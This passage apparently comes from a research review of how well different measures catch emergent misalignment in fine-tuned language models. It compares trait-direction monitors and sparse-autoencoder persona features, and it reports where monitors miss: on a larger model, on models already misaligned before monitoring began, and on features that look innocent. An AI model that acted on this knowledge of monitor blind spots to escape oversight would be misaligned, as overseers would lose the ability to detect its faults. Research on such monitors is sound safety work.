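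The study also compares measures of named traits with measures that don't specify a trait. The table gives the share of misaligned checkpoints that each measure missed and the share of safe checkpoints that it flagged.

| Measure | Names a trait | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement along seven traits | Yes | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement along an "evil" direction | Yes | 3.7% | 25.5% |
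| Norm of the learned weights, layer by layer | No | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Movement along the seven main directions of change | No | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Total movement of the activations | No | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | No | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | No | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Total norm of the learned weights | No | 50.2% | 16.7% |

Naming the right traits cut the misses roughly tenfold compared with the best unnamed measures. Seven unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9%, so having seven numbers doesn't explain the advantage. But the unnamed measures depend on labels more than the table suggests, because Nghiem and colleagues used runs they had already scored for misalignment to convert every measure into a predicted misalignment rate. Without those scores, nobody would know how large a change in each measure should trigger an alarm.

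Total movement is a poor guide to misalignment, as a matched control shows. The researchers trained each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on safe answers to the same questions. In two of the models, safe training moved the activations 65% and 72% as far along the seven traits as dangerous training did, yet misalignment stayed below 0.5%. The pattern across the traits still separated the two conditions fairly well, missing 6.2% of misaligned checkpoints, with 0.9% false alarms.

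The monitor doesn't transfer reliably. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the version fitted to the smaller models missed every misaligned checkpoint, and refitting it reduced the misses to 16.4%. Even after refitting, it failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. The mouse trained only with corner cheese had likewise acquired its fault before monitoring started.

### Persona features

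Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, came closer to finding a change before naming it. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and ranked the features by how much more active they became after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. One of the top features responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers.

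*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open models. Adding a single feature raised misalignment to as much as 62%, and steering could also bring misaligned models almost back to their original rates. The evidence that such features affect behaviour is therefore much stronger than the evidence that gradient spikes or rotations do.

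The toxic feature also gave a kind of early signal, responding to smaller amounts of bad data than the behavioural test did. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the feature's activity rose substantially with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Each of these points is a separate finished model, so the experiment doesn't show how many training steps before misalignment the feature would rise in a single run.

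Wang and colleagues could rank the features without a test for misalignment. When they used only the fine-tuning data, the toxic feature and three related to sarcasm were still among the top 100. They did need such a test to find which of the 100 caused harm, because they had to steer the model with each feature and score its answers. They acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case, with brief fine-tuning and a fault they already knew about. Someone who didn't suspect a fault could still have read through examples for all 100 features and would probably have noticed a toxic character, but might have missed a feature for something as innocent-looking as the top-left corner.
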